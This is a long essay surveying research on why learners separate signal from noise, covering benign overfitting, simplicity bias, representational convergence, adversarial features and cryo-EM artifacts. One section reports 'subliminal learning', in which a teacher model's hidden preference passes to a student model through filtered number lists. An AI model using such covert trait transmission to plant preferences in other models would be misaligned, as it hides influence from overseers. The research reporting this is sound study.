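Suppose there are 100 examples, one strong direction with a variance of 1, and 10,000 weak directions with a variance of 0.001 each. The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The weak parts of different examples are almost perpendicular, because their dot product is typically only about 0.1. The learner can therefore fit the error in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's weak part to its coefficients, which changes the prediction for a new example by only about 0.1/10, or 1%, of the error. The effects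 of 100 such errors partly cancel, and together they add about 0.01σ² to the expected squared error.

The learner keeps most of the signal, even though it also fits all the noise, because all 100 examples give consistent evidence about the strong direction. It multiplies that direction's true coefficient by about 100/(100 + 10), or 0.91.

The general result uses two measures of how many weak directions there are. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances from largest to smallest, then

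r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ²

where the sums run over all directions after the first k. Let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. Up to constant factors, the cost of fitting the noise is

σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

In the example, k is 1 and R₁ is 10,000, so fitting the noise adds about 0.02σ² to the error. For the fit to preserve the signal as well, the total variance has to be small compared with n.

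These conditions are easy to break. If there are only 200 weak directions with the same total variance, fitting the noise adds about σ² to the error, because the weak parts of different examples overlap too much. If there are 10,000 with a variance of 0.1 each, the learner keeps only 100/1,100, or 9%, of the coefficient in the strong direction. With infinitely many directions whose variances stay fixed as examples are added, the conditions are very narrow. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances proportional to 1/(k lnᵝ(k + 1)) meet them for any β above 1, but variances that fall as 1/k or 1/k² don't.

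The learner's choice among perfect fits matters too. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero always finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because each step adds multiples of training examples, and the only perfect fit that can be built that way is the smallest one. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) examines learners that minimize other measures of size, such as the sum of absolute values. With that measure, whether fitting the noise is harmless can depend on whether the data follow a bell curve.

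These results show that a learner can fit noise exactly and still predict well, but they depend on where the signal lies. Preferring small coefficients amounts to assuming that the signal probably lies in directions of high variance. If the true relation ran along a direction of low variance, the learner would fail to separate it from the noise.

### When an outlier is signal

Memorizing an odd example can also be useful. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that natural data contain many rare types, such as an unusual breed of dog photographed from behind. A learner that sees one such example can't tell whether it is an error or the only training example of a type that will appear again. If rare types together make up enough of the data, the learner does better by fitting the example.

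If 5,000 rare types each make up one in 50,000 photographs, about 37% of them, or 1,840, will appear exactly once in a training set of 50,000. Those 1,840 types will make up about 3.7% of new photographs, so a learner that dismissed every type it saw only once as noise could lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang then looked for this effect in image collections. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and counted an example as memorized if networks usually labeled it correctly when they had trained on it but not otherwise. Removing memorized examples hurt accuracy on new images more than removing the same number of random ones. Many memorized photographs closely resembled particular test photographs that the networks got right only when they had trained on the memorized one. Others were mislabeled or ambiguous, so the networks memorized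 real noise as well as rare types. The argument also depends on how common rare types are, which the learner can't tell from a single example.

### Evidence for a built-in preference

None of this explains why networks do so well on ordinary examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data and neural networks share a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity.

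A network that assigns probabilities to labels can be used to compress them. A sender transmits the network, then uses log₂(1/probability) bits to encode each label. Random labels for CIFAR-10 would take log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits each. The actual labels took far less in total, even counting the bits for the network and the decoding program. The same was true of most of the other datasets tested, which included tables of figures as well as photographs. Since hardly any random labelings can be compressed much, these labels almost certainly didn't come from the uniform distribution that some no-free-lunch theorems assume.

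Next they gave a network a task that didn't suit its design. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs. Such networks assume that neighboring pixels are related, which wasn't true here. To find out what a preference for compressible rules could explain, Goldblum and colleagues used the bound

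true error ≤ training error + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where K is the length in bits of the compressed network, n the number of examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. For CIFAR-10, a network stored as 1.6 million 32-bit numbers would give a bound of about 19, which is useless for an error rate. If the network could be compressed to 2,000 bits, the second term would be only 0.12. For the tables, the bound came close to the networks' actual test error.

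Goldblum and colleagues also studied language models. GPT-3 assigned exponentially higher probability to sequences that a short formula produces, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to sequences that needed long formulas. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the large amount of human writing it was trained on. A test of GPT-2, a smaller model, is better evidence because its weights were random and it had seen no data. Each random setting of the weights produced a sequence of ten symbols, and sequences that repeated a short unit, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, appeared exponentially more often than irregular ones.

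Showing that a preference for simplicity causes good predictions requires varying the preference while keeping the data the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this with functions of seven yes-or-no variables. These variables have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. They trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted the training data. They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

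Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 units and varied how strongly the networks preferred simple functions by changing the spread of the random starting weights. The preference was strong with a spread of 1 and weaker with a spread of 8. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

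At a spread of 8, the weaker preference for simplicity still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It failed because complex functions are so numerous, with roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally probable, which is roughly how the networks with a spread of 1 behaved. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as probable as those of complexity 50. A learner with this weaker preference will nearly always find a complex function that happens to fit the data.

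Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks whose starting weights were more widely spread made more errors on new images, and their disadvantage shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. This is good evidence that the preference for simplicity matters, although the spread of the weights may also affect training in other ways.

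This does not show that simplicity always helps. Mingard and colleagues note that their three learners would do equally well on average over all targets. In the talk *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, co-author Louis (2025) likewise cautions that the preference helps only if simple functions describe the data. There is some evidence that they do for handwritten digits, since each image has 784 pixels but the images vary in only about 15 effective dimensions.

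### Simple rules that mislead

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a simple rule that fits the training data well but fails elsewhere, as when a speech program recognizes a word by the speaker's pitch. In one well-known case, a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds appear against water. The background is easier to learn than the shape of a bill or a foot, so a preference for simplicity leads the network to rely on the background.

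Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict when networks take shortcuts. They treat the network as if it were choosing the shortest two-part description of the labels. For a model p and N examples, the part of the cost that depends on the choice of model is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits it needs per label, compared with the true probabilities. The first term stays the same as data accumulate and the second grows, so the best model can change.

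Imagine a network that has to judge whether a handwritten digit is small or large. It could use the digit's color, its shape, or a set of watermarks that are hard to learn but reveal where the image came from. Suppose the three models take 100, 1,000 and 10,000 bits to describe and need 0.3, 0.1 and 0 extra bits per label. Their costs are:

| Training examples | Color | Shape | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
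| 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The color is the best choice with up to 4,500 examples, the shape with 4,500 to 90,000, and the watermarks with more than 90,000. If only the shape stays reliable in new surroundings, more data first helps the learner and later hurts it.

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on digit images with added colors and watermarks. They studied the switch from color to shape and the switch from shape to watermarks in separate experiments, varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change.

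The theory measures a model's length by how much error a network makes while learning it, so "simple" here means quick for that kind of network to learn. The theory predicts that networks learn easy features first. More impressively, it also predicts how much data they need before they switch from an easy feature to a better one, which depends on the features' reliability as well as their difficulty. The images were artificial and their features easy to separate, so the theory may be less accurate for ordinary photographs.

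### Whether a theorem supports the preference

Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that explanations based on simplicity are incomplete. In classical learning theory, simplicity means the low capacity of a model class, and a theorem connects low capacity to a small generalization gap. In the newer explanations, simplicity is a property of individual models, such as small weights, smooth curves or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about individual models, so the claim that simple ones predict better is an assumption about the world. The claim also depends on the language or set of weights used to describe the models. Calling these properties simplicity makes the preference for them look like an application of Occam's razor, the old principle of preferring the simpler explanation.

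The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used looks like a counterexample, because it contains the description length K of a single network. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how much prior probability a learner gave to the models it ends up with. Another member of the family, which Louis presents, limits the error to roughly

(ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

where m is the number of training examples and P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits all their labels. With 64 yes-or-no labels and δ = 0.05, a prior that treats all functions alike has a P(S) of 2⁻⁶⁴, which gives a useless bound of 0.74. If one random network in 10,000 fitted the labels, the bound would be 0.19.

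Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reply that such bounds are tight only when the prior suits the data, so the explanation still relies on an assumption about the problem. They are right, but they give the bounds too little credit. The bounds hold whether or not the world is simple, provided that the researcher chose the prior or code before seeing the data and that new examples come from the same source. The researcher can then check whether a fitted network has a short description. Networks fitted to real labels often do, while those fitted to random labels do not. Together, the bound and this observation explain why the compressed networks predict well, but not why the real labels had short descriptions in the first place.

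The bounds are also much less useful for networks that have memorized noise, so the objection stands for this case, which began the debate. Suppose a tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels have been replaced with randomly chosen wrong categories. Recording which labels are wrong and which category each was given takes about 39,300 bits, so a network that fits them all needs a description at least about that long. Goldblum and colleagues' bound then can't rule out an error of 52% on new photographs with the same kind of label noise, even if the actual error is close to the minimum of 10%.

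Ebtekar and colleagues give a different answer. They prove that, even if the world isn't simple, another method can do much better than Solomonoff induction only if its code already contains information about the data. They argue that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, since their designs can carry out increasingly general computations and have less and less built-in knowledge about particular subjects. Evolution may have begun in a similar way. Molecules can form simple computing machines, so the functions that small circuits compute would have been common from the beginning, much as simple functions are common among networks with random weights.

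Ebtekar and colleagues' answer doesn't close the gap, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that any method will predict well. They also say the evidence that real systems approximate Solomonoff's method is preliminary.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn consider three other ways to fill the gap. The first is to say that the world is simple, but the main evidence for this is the success of learning, which is what needs explaining. The second is to say that people make data simple when they choose, crop and sort it. That may be true of curated photographs, but it is less convincing for text that programs collect from the internet with little selection. The third is to look for the structure that matters in each subject. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that networks succeed on images because natural images have particular statistical patterns, such as regularities that recur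 across scales.

The third approach fits the evidence best, although accepting it means giving up hope of a general law. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the usual preference for simplicity is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including some with tables of numbers. Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables doesn't contradict this, because a preference can beat guessing by a wide margin without being the best one for the task.

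### Keeping every model that fits

All these explanations assume that a learner should end up with one model. The economist Charles Manski thinks this is often a mistake. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he finds no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he recommends reporting the predictions of every plausible hypothesis that fits the data.

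Manski's main example is missing data. Suppose 70% of the people in a survey answer, and 40% of those say they are ill. The share of everyone surveyed who is ill could then be anywhere from 28%, if none of the people who didn't answer are ill, to 58%, if all of them are. Many researchers would assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, and report 40%. Surveying a hundred times as many people with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range. Only a different kind of data or a further assumption can narrow it, and Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

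Someone who has to act can still do so without choosing a hypothesis. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two steps. The first is to discard any action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse. The second is to choose among the rest by a reasonable rule, because no rule is best in every case. Manski favors minimax regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best one available if a given hypothesis is true. Suppose a doctor has two models that fit a patient's records equally well, and the numbers below measure the patient's health:

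| Action | If the illness will progress | If it won't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Watch and wait | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Treat late | 35 | 90 | 45 |

Treating late is worse than watching in both cases, so the doctor can discard it. Of the two remaining options, treating now has the smaller maximum regret. A doctor who relied only on the simpler model would watch and wait if it predicted no progression.

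This is good advice when a few models remain and a mistake would have serious consequences. It doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias, because someone has to decide which hypotheses are plausible. Manski accepts that inference needs assumptions as well as data, and calls credibility subjective. The modulo-19 problem shows how much the answer depends on those assumptions. Exactly 19 polynomials of degree three or less fit the three known values, and together they give every possible answer for f(0). The range narrows to one answer only if we assume a straight line.

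## Whether different learners find the same signal

Many hypotheses usually fit a learner's data, so two learners could easily choose different ones. If learners with different designs, data and goals still find the same patterns, those patterns are probably features of the world. If they find different patterns that work about equally well, the difference must come at least partly from the learners.

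The five views predict agreement under different conditions:

| What separates signal from noise | When two learners should agree |
|---|---|
| The data | When one description of the data is clearly the shortest |
| The investigator's purpose | When they have the same target |
| Prior assumptions | When their priors are alike, or the data can tell their hypotheses apart |
| Tests against chance and new data | When only one pattern passes |
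| Computing power | When they have similar resources |

Since every view allows for some agreement, agreement favors the first view only if the learners differ in purpose, priors and computing power.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each photograph or sentence it processes into a list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because one network may spread over fifty numbers what another stores in one.

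Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. To measure agreement between networks A and B, they find the k nearest neighbors of each input i in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and calculate

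score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

which is 1 if the neighbors are always the same. To compare a vision network with a language network, they give one a photograph and the other its caption. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, chance alone gives a score of about 0.01.

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language networks that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks. But the agreement score between language and vision reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

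In a 2015 experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. The combined network still worked well, even though one of the two had learned to recognize objects and the other to recognize places.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and a preference for simplicity narrows the choice further. They also prove convergence in an idealized world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. At best, such a network's measure of similarity equals, up to a constant,

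log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, so do their images and so do their sentences. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

Real images and sentences don't match up this neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", a sentence that no photograph fully conveys. They found that language and vision networks agreed more when captions were more detailed, as we would expect if missing information had limited their agreement.

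### How much agreement survives closer checks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated networks. One popular measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. The paper's analysis implies that if two networks represent each of n inputs as d numbers of independent noise, their linear CKA will average roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 numbers and 1,024 inputs, that is one half. Wider networks therefore look more alike even if they share nothing. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score highly by luck.

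To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the photographs many times and record the best match after each shuffle. They then find the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and replace the original score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ. If τ is 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language networks, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language networks' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

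*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement isn't limited to close neighbors. For each network, the researchers drew the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, then counted how many links two networks shared. This overlap also rose with the networks' ability, but the trend flattened as they required the lengths of shared links to match more closely. Even at the middle setting, a shared link that was 1% longer in one network than in the other counted for only 0.37 of a match.

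A more damaging objection concerns the number of photographs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that if there are only 1,024 to choose from, both networks may pick some other car as the nearest neighbor of a car. With millions available, the vision network may find a car in the same pose while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. When they searched 15 million examples instead of 1,024, the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million. But pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger searches, so large collections don't make agreement impossible. (One of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, which we would expect to agree.)

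When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighborhood at 1% of the examples as the collection grew, agreement between vision and language networks stayed stable. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the trend in which models with better reasoning scores agreed more with vision networks.

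Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this last result partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between 21 language models' scores on a broad knowledge test and their agreement with a vision network was 0.66, compared with 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. Ability at mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language networks had agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. They again used 1,024 examples, so they answered the objection about newer models but not the one about fine detail.

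Even if two networks agreed perfectly, that wouldn't show what their shared patterns represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network responds in the same way to horses and to cows seen at dusk, the response may represent "horse" and be mistaken for the cows, or it may represent "horse or cow at dusk" and be correct for both. Similarity scores can't show which interpretation is right. Two networks could also agree because both learned the same shortcut, such as recognizing water birds by the water behind them.

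### When one learner's concepts must translate into another's

These experiments show how far particular networks agree, but not when agreement is guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical answer in *Natural Latents*. A latent is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. Two learners can make identical predictions using different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other has chosen.

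Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), so once we know Λ, seeing one part doesn't help us predict the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it accurately from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion are almost useless for predicting those in a distant portion.

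The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Λ′ satisfies mediation and Λ satisfies redundancy. Given Λ′, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ, and two independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. Λ therefore has a single value once we know Λ′. Since a natural latent satisfies both conditions, two natural latents for the same observations determine each other.

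The converse also holds. If a learner's latent satisfies mediation but not redundancy, it is not guaranteed to be a function of the other learner's latent. The other learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, since both satisfy mediation, and a latent that is a function of each of them is redundant by definition.

The theorem also tolerates errors. If mediation holds to within a bits and redundancy to within b bits, the uncertainty about Λ given Λ′ is at most a + 2b bits. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side won the first, so b is 0.058. The tosses are independent given the bias, so a is zero, and knowing the bias therefore leaves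 at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won.

The theorem assumes that both learners already make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations in the same way, and that each learner's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Because of the first assumption, the theorem doesn't cover a pair of learners in which one expects green emeralds and the other expects grue ones, if the observations include emeralds first examined after time t. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, a single reading of lead's melting point doesn't determine the true value, though the average of thousands very nearly does.

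The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can carry out the translation. If one learner's latent is an encrypted version of the temperature, it determines the temperature, but a learner without the key may never be able to decrypt it. The theorem helps explain why learners whose predictions agree might share a concept such as temperature, but not why their predictions came to agree.

### Patterns that networks use and people don't see

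Changes too small for people to notice can make a vision network misclassify an image. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often exploit real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as quirks of the networks.

For a problem with two categories, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f(x) of an image useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning the feature helps predict the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after someone makes the most harmful allowed small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

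Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for learning. They slightly changed a photograph of a dog, for example, until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the new categories at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat.

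| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. Someone who learned the categories by looking at the pictures in the second altered set would do worse, because they would call every dog a cat. Gabriel Goh found that the changes to the randomly labeled images also slightly strengthened some robust features, which could account for a little of the networks' success. That can't explain the results on the second set, where the labels followed a fixed rule, because the visible features there point to the wrong category.

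The networks had therefore learned patterns that people would dismiss as noise, yet these patterns predicted new data. Different networks also tend to learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images they had altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the same kind of alteration.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network couldn't learn anything useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases bugs, because they come from blind spots in one network's weights. Networks and people may also disagree less than they seem to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognize, such as a dog's nose or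 a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which non-robust features count as useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone, as it can from natural images.

People and networks can also rank visible features differently. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes tests with images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two correctly, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 chose the shape 42.9%, 31.2% and 17.2% of the time.

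The size of this difference depends on the test and on how the networks were trained. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) tested networks more like psychologists test children, and found that the networks preferred shape. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a 2021 comparison of 52 networks found that some newer ones relied more on shape, including those trained to resist adversarial examples and those trained on captioned images, but they still relied on texture much more than people did. Vision models have changed a great deal since then, so these results may not hold for the best models of 2026.

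### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which a learner's starting weights determined what it found in its data. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal more often than it had before the training. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurs mainly when the teacher and student start as copies of the same model.

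Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which they estimate as

v = average activity with the instruction − average activity with a neutral one

This shift makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it a preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. When they added v to a model without the instruction, students trained on its numbers acquired the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding v did not make the model name the animal,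 and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

Models with different weights link cats and numbers differently. Blank and colleagues found that shifting one model, OLMo, toward an animal or emotion made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, had written under an instruction matching that animal or emotion.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it with LoRA, a training method that adds a limited adjustment to a model's original weights. The rank of the adjustment sets how many independent directions it can use. Before training, their model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they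 trained all the weights freely. At rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9% when they asked the questions without the standard opening instructions used in training.

The student model often picks up the topic more than the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher that hated cats did so in 39% of answers.

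In subliminal learning, the pattern exists in the data, not only in the learner. The teacher's numbers differ from those of an ordinary model, and with enough of them any learner could detect an excess of certain digits. But the connection between those digits and cats depends on the learner. A model similar to the teacher can pick up a preference for cats from the numbers, while other learners can find only that the lists are slightly unusual.

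### Separating the possible causes of agreement

Most large networks have similar designs, learn from overlapping data, and train for similar goals. If shared starting weights can make two models find the same thing in a list of numbers, these similarities could explain some of the networks' agreement about photographs and text.

Some evidence suggests that models resemble each other because of their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 after training. The higher figure may partly reflect the flaw that Gröger and colleagues identified, since CKA can be high for unrelated networks. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also used CKA and found that three models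 of one basic design were more like each other than like a model of another design. The nearest-neighbor score didn't show this difference.

Other experiments show that networks can share data and a goal yet represent the data differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) compared networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs about equally well. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that had different training histories but reached the same accuracy on handwritten digits. Their internal differences lasted through 50,000 updates of shared training.

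These networks were small and had narrow tasks, but Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among capable, general networks. According to the overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), theorists have proved that networks reach matching representations if training finds the best possible solution and the data source meets certain conditions, but nobody fully knows how widely convergence occurs in practice.

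The comparison between vision and language only partly avoids the problem of shared data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they tend to photograph and mention the same things. Some of the agreement between the two kinds of network may therefore come from what people consider worth noticing.

To separate causes like these, researchers have to vary them one at a time. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a design in which pairs of networks train with a controlled amount of overlap in their data or their tasks. A fuller test could use two artificial worlds that contain the same objects but combine them differently. In one, spoons usually appear with bowls, and in the other they usually appear with bicycles. Researchers would train many networks from separate random starting weights, show them all the same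 test objects, and compare pairs that have different things in common:

| What the two networks share | What high agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the world, with separate examples, different designs and different goals | Both found regularities in the world |
| Only the design | The design produces the agreement |
| Only the training goal | The goal produces the agreement |
| The world and the exact training examples | If higher than for the world alone, both learned accidents of the examples |

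The researchers would need to shuffle the test objects, as Gröger and colleagues did, to correct for chance, and to include enough objects to test for fine detail. They should also compare untrained networks and networks that share their starting weights. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether the agreement in the first row keeps growing, as Huh and colleagues predict, or stops at broad categories.

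## How far analysts and annotators agree on what is noise

Two neural networks can agree because they share a design or starting weights, and people can agree because they share an expectation. If everyone looks for the same pattern with the same method, they may all find it in data that contain only noise. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two analysts who report different results may have answered different questions.

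### Finding Einstein in noise

In cryo-electron microscopy, biologists freeze many copies of a molecule and image them with an electron beam. The beam damages the molecules, so they have to keep the exposure low, and the pictures are mostly noise. The copies also lie at unknown positions and angles. Researchers locate the copies in the pictures, align them and average them to cancel the noise and show the molecule.

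Aligning and averaging images can produce a picture from pure noise. If someone takes thousands of images of noise, shifts each one to match a photograph of Einstein as closely as possible, and averages them, the result will look like Einstein. Without the shifts, the average would be blank. In 2013, critics argued that a published structure of an HIV protein might have come from noise in this way. The researchers who published it disputed this.

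A noise image is as likely to match the photograph negatively as positively, so its match score averages zero. But shifting the image to where it matches best selects the highest of many scores. If there are 100 possible shifts, and their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with variance 1, the highest score averages about 2.5. Each shifted image therefore contains a trace of Einstein, and when the images are averaged, the traces add up and the rest cancels. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) explains that the waves in the average have the same positions as those in the photograph, which helps to make the face recognizable even though their strengths differ from the photograph's.

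A related bias can enter earlier, during particle picking, when software searches large images for patches that might contain a molecule. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, analyze a common method that compares each patch y with several templates x₁, x₂ and so on, which show the expected molecule from different angles. The software keeps a patch if

max ⟨y, x_ℓ⟩ ≥ T

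where ⟨y, x⟩ is the match score, the sum of the products of corresponding pixels, and T is a threshold. Each template is scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.

To see what this does to pure noise, take a single template x and independent bell-curve noise with variance 1 in each pixel. We can split any patch into two parts:

y = ⟨y, x⟩x + r

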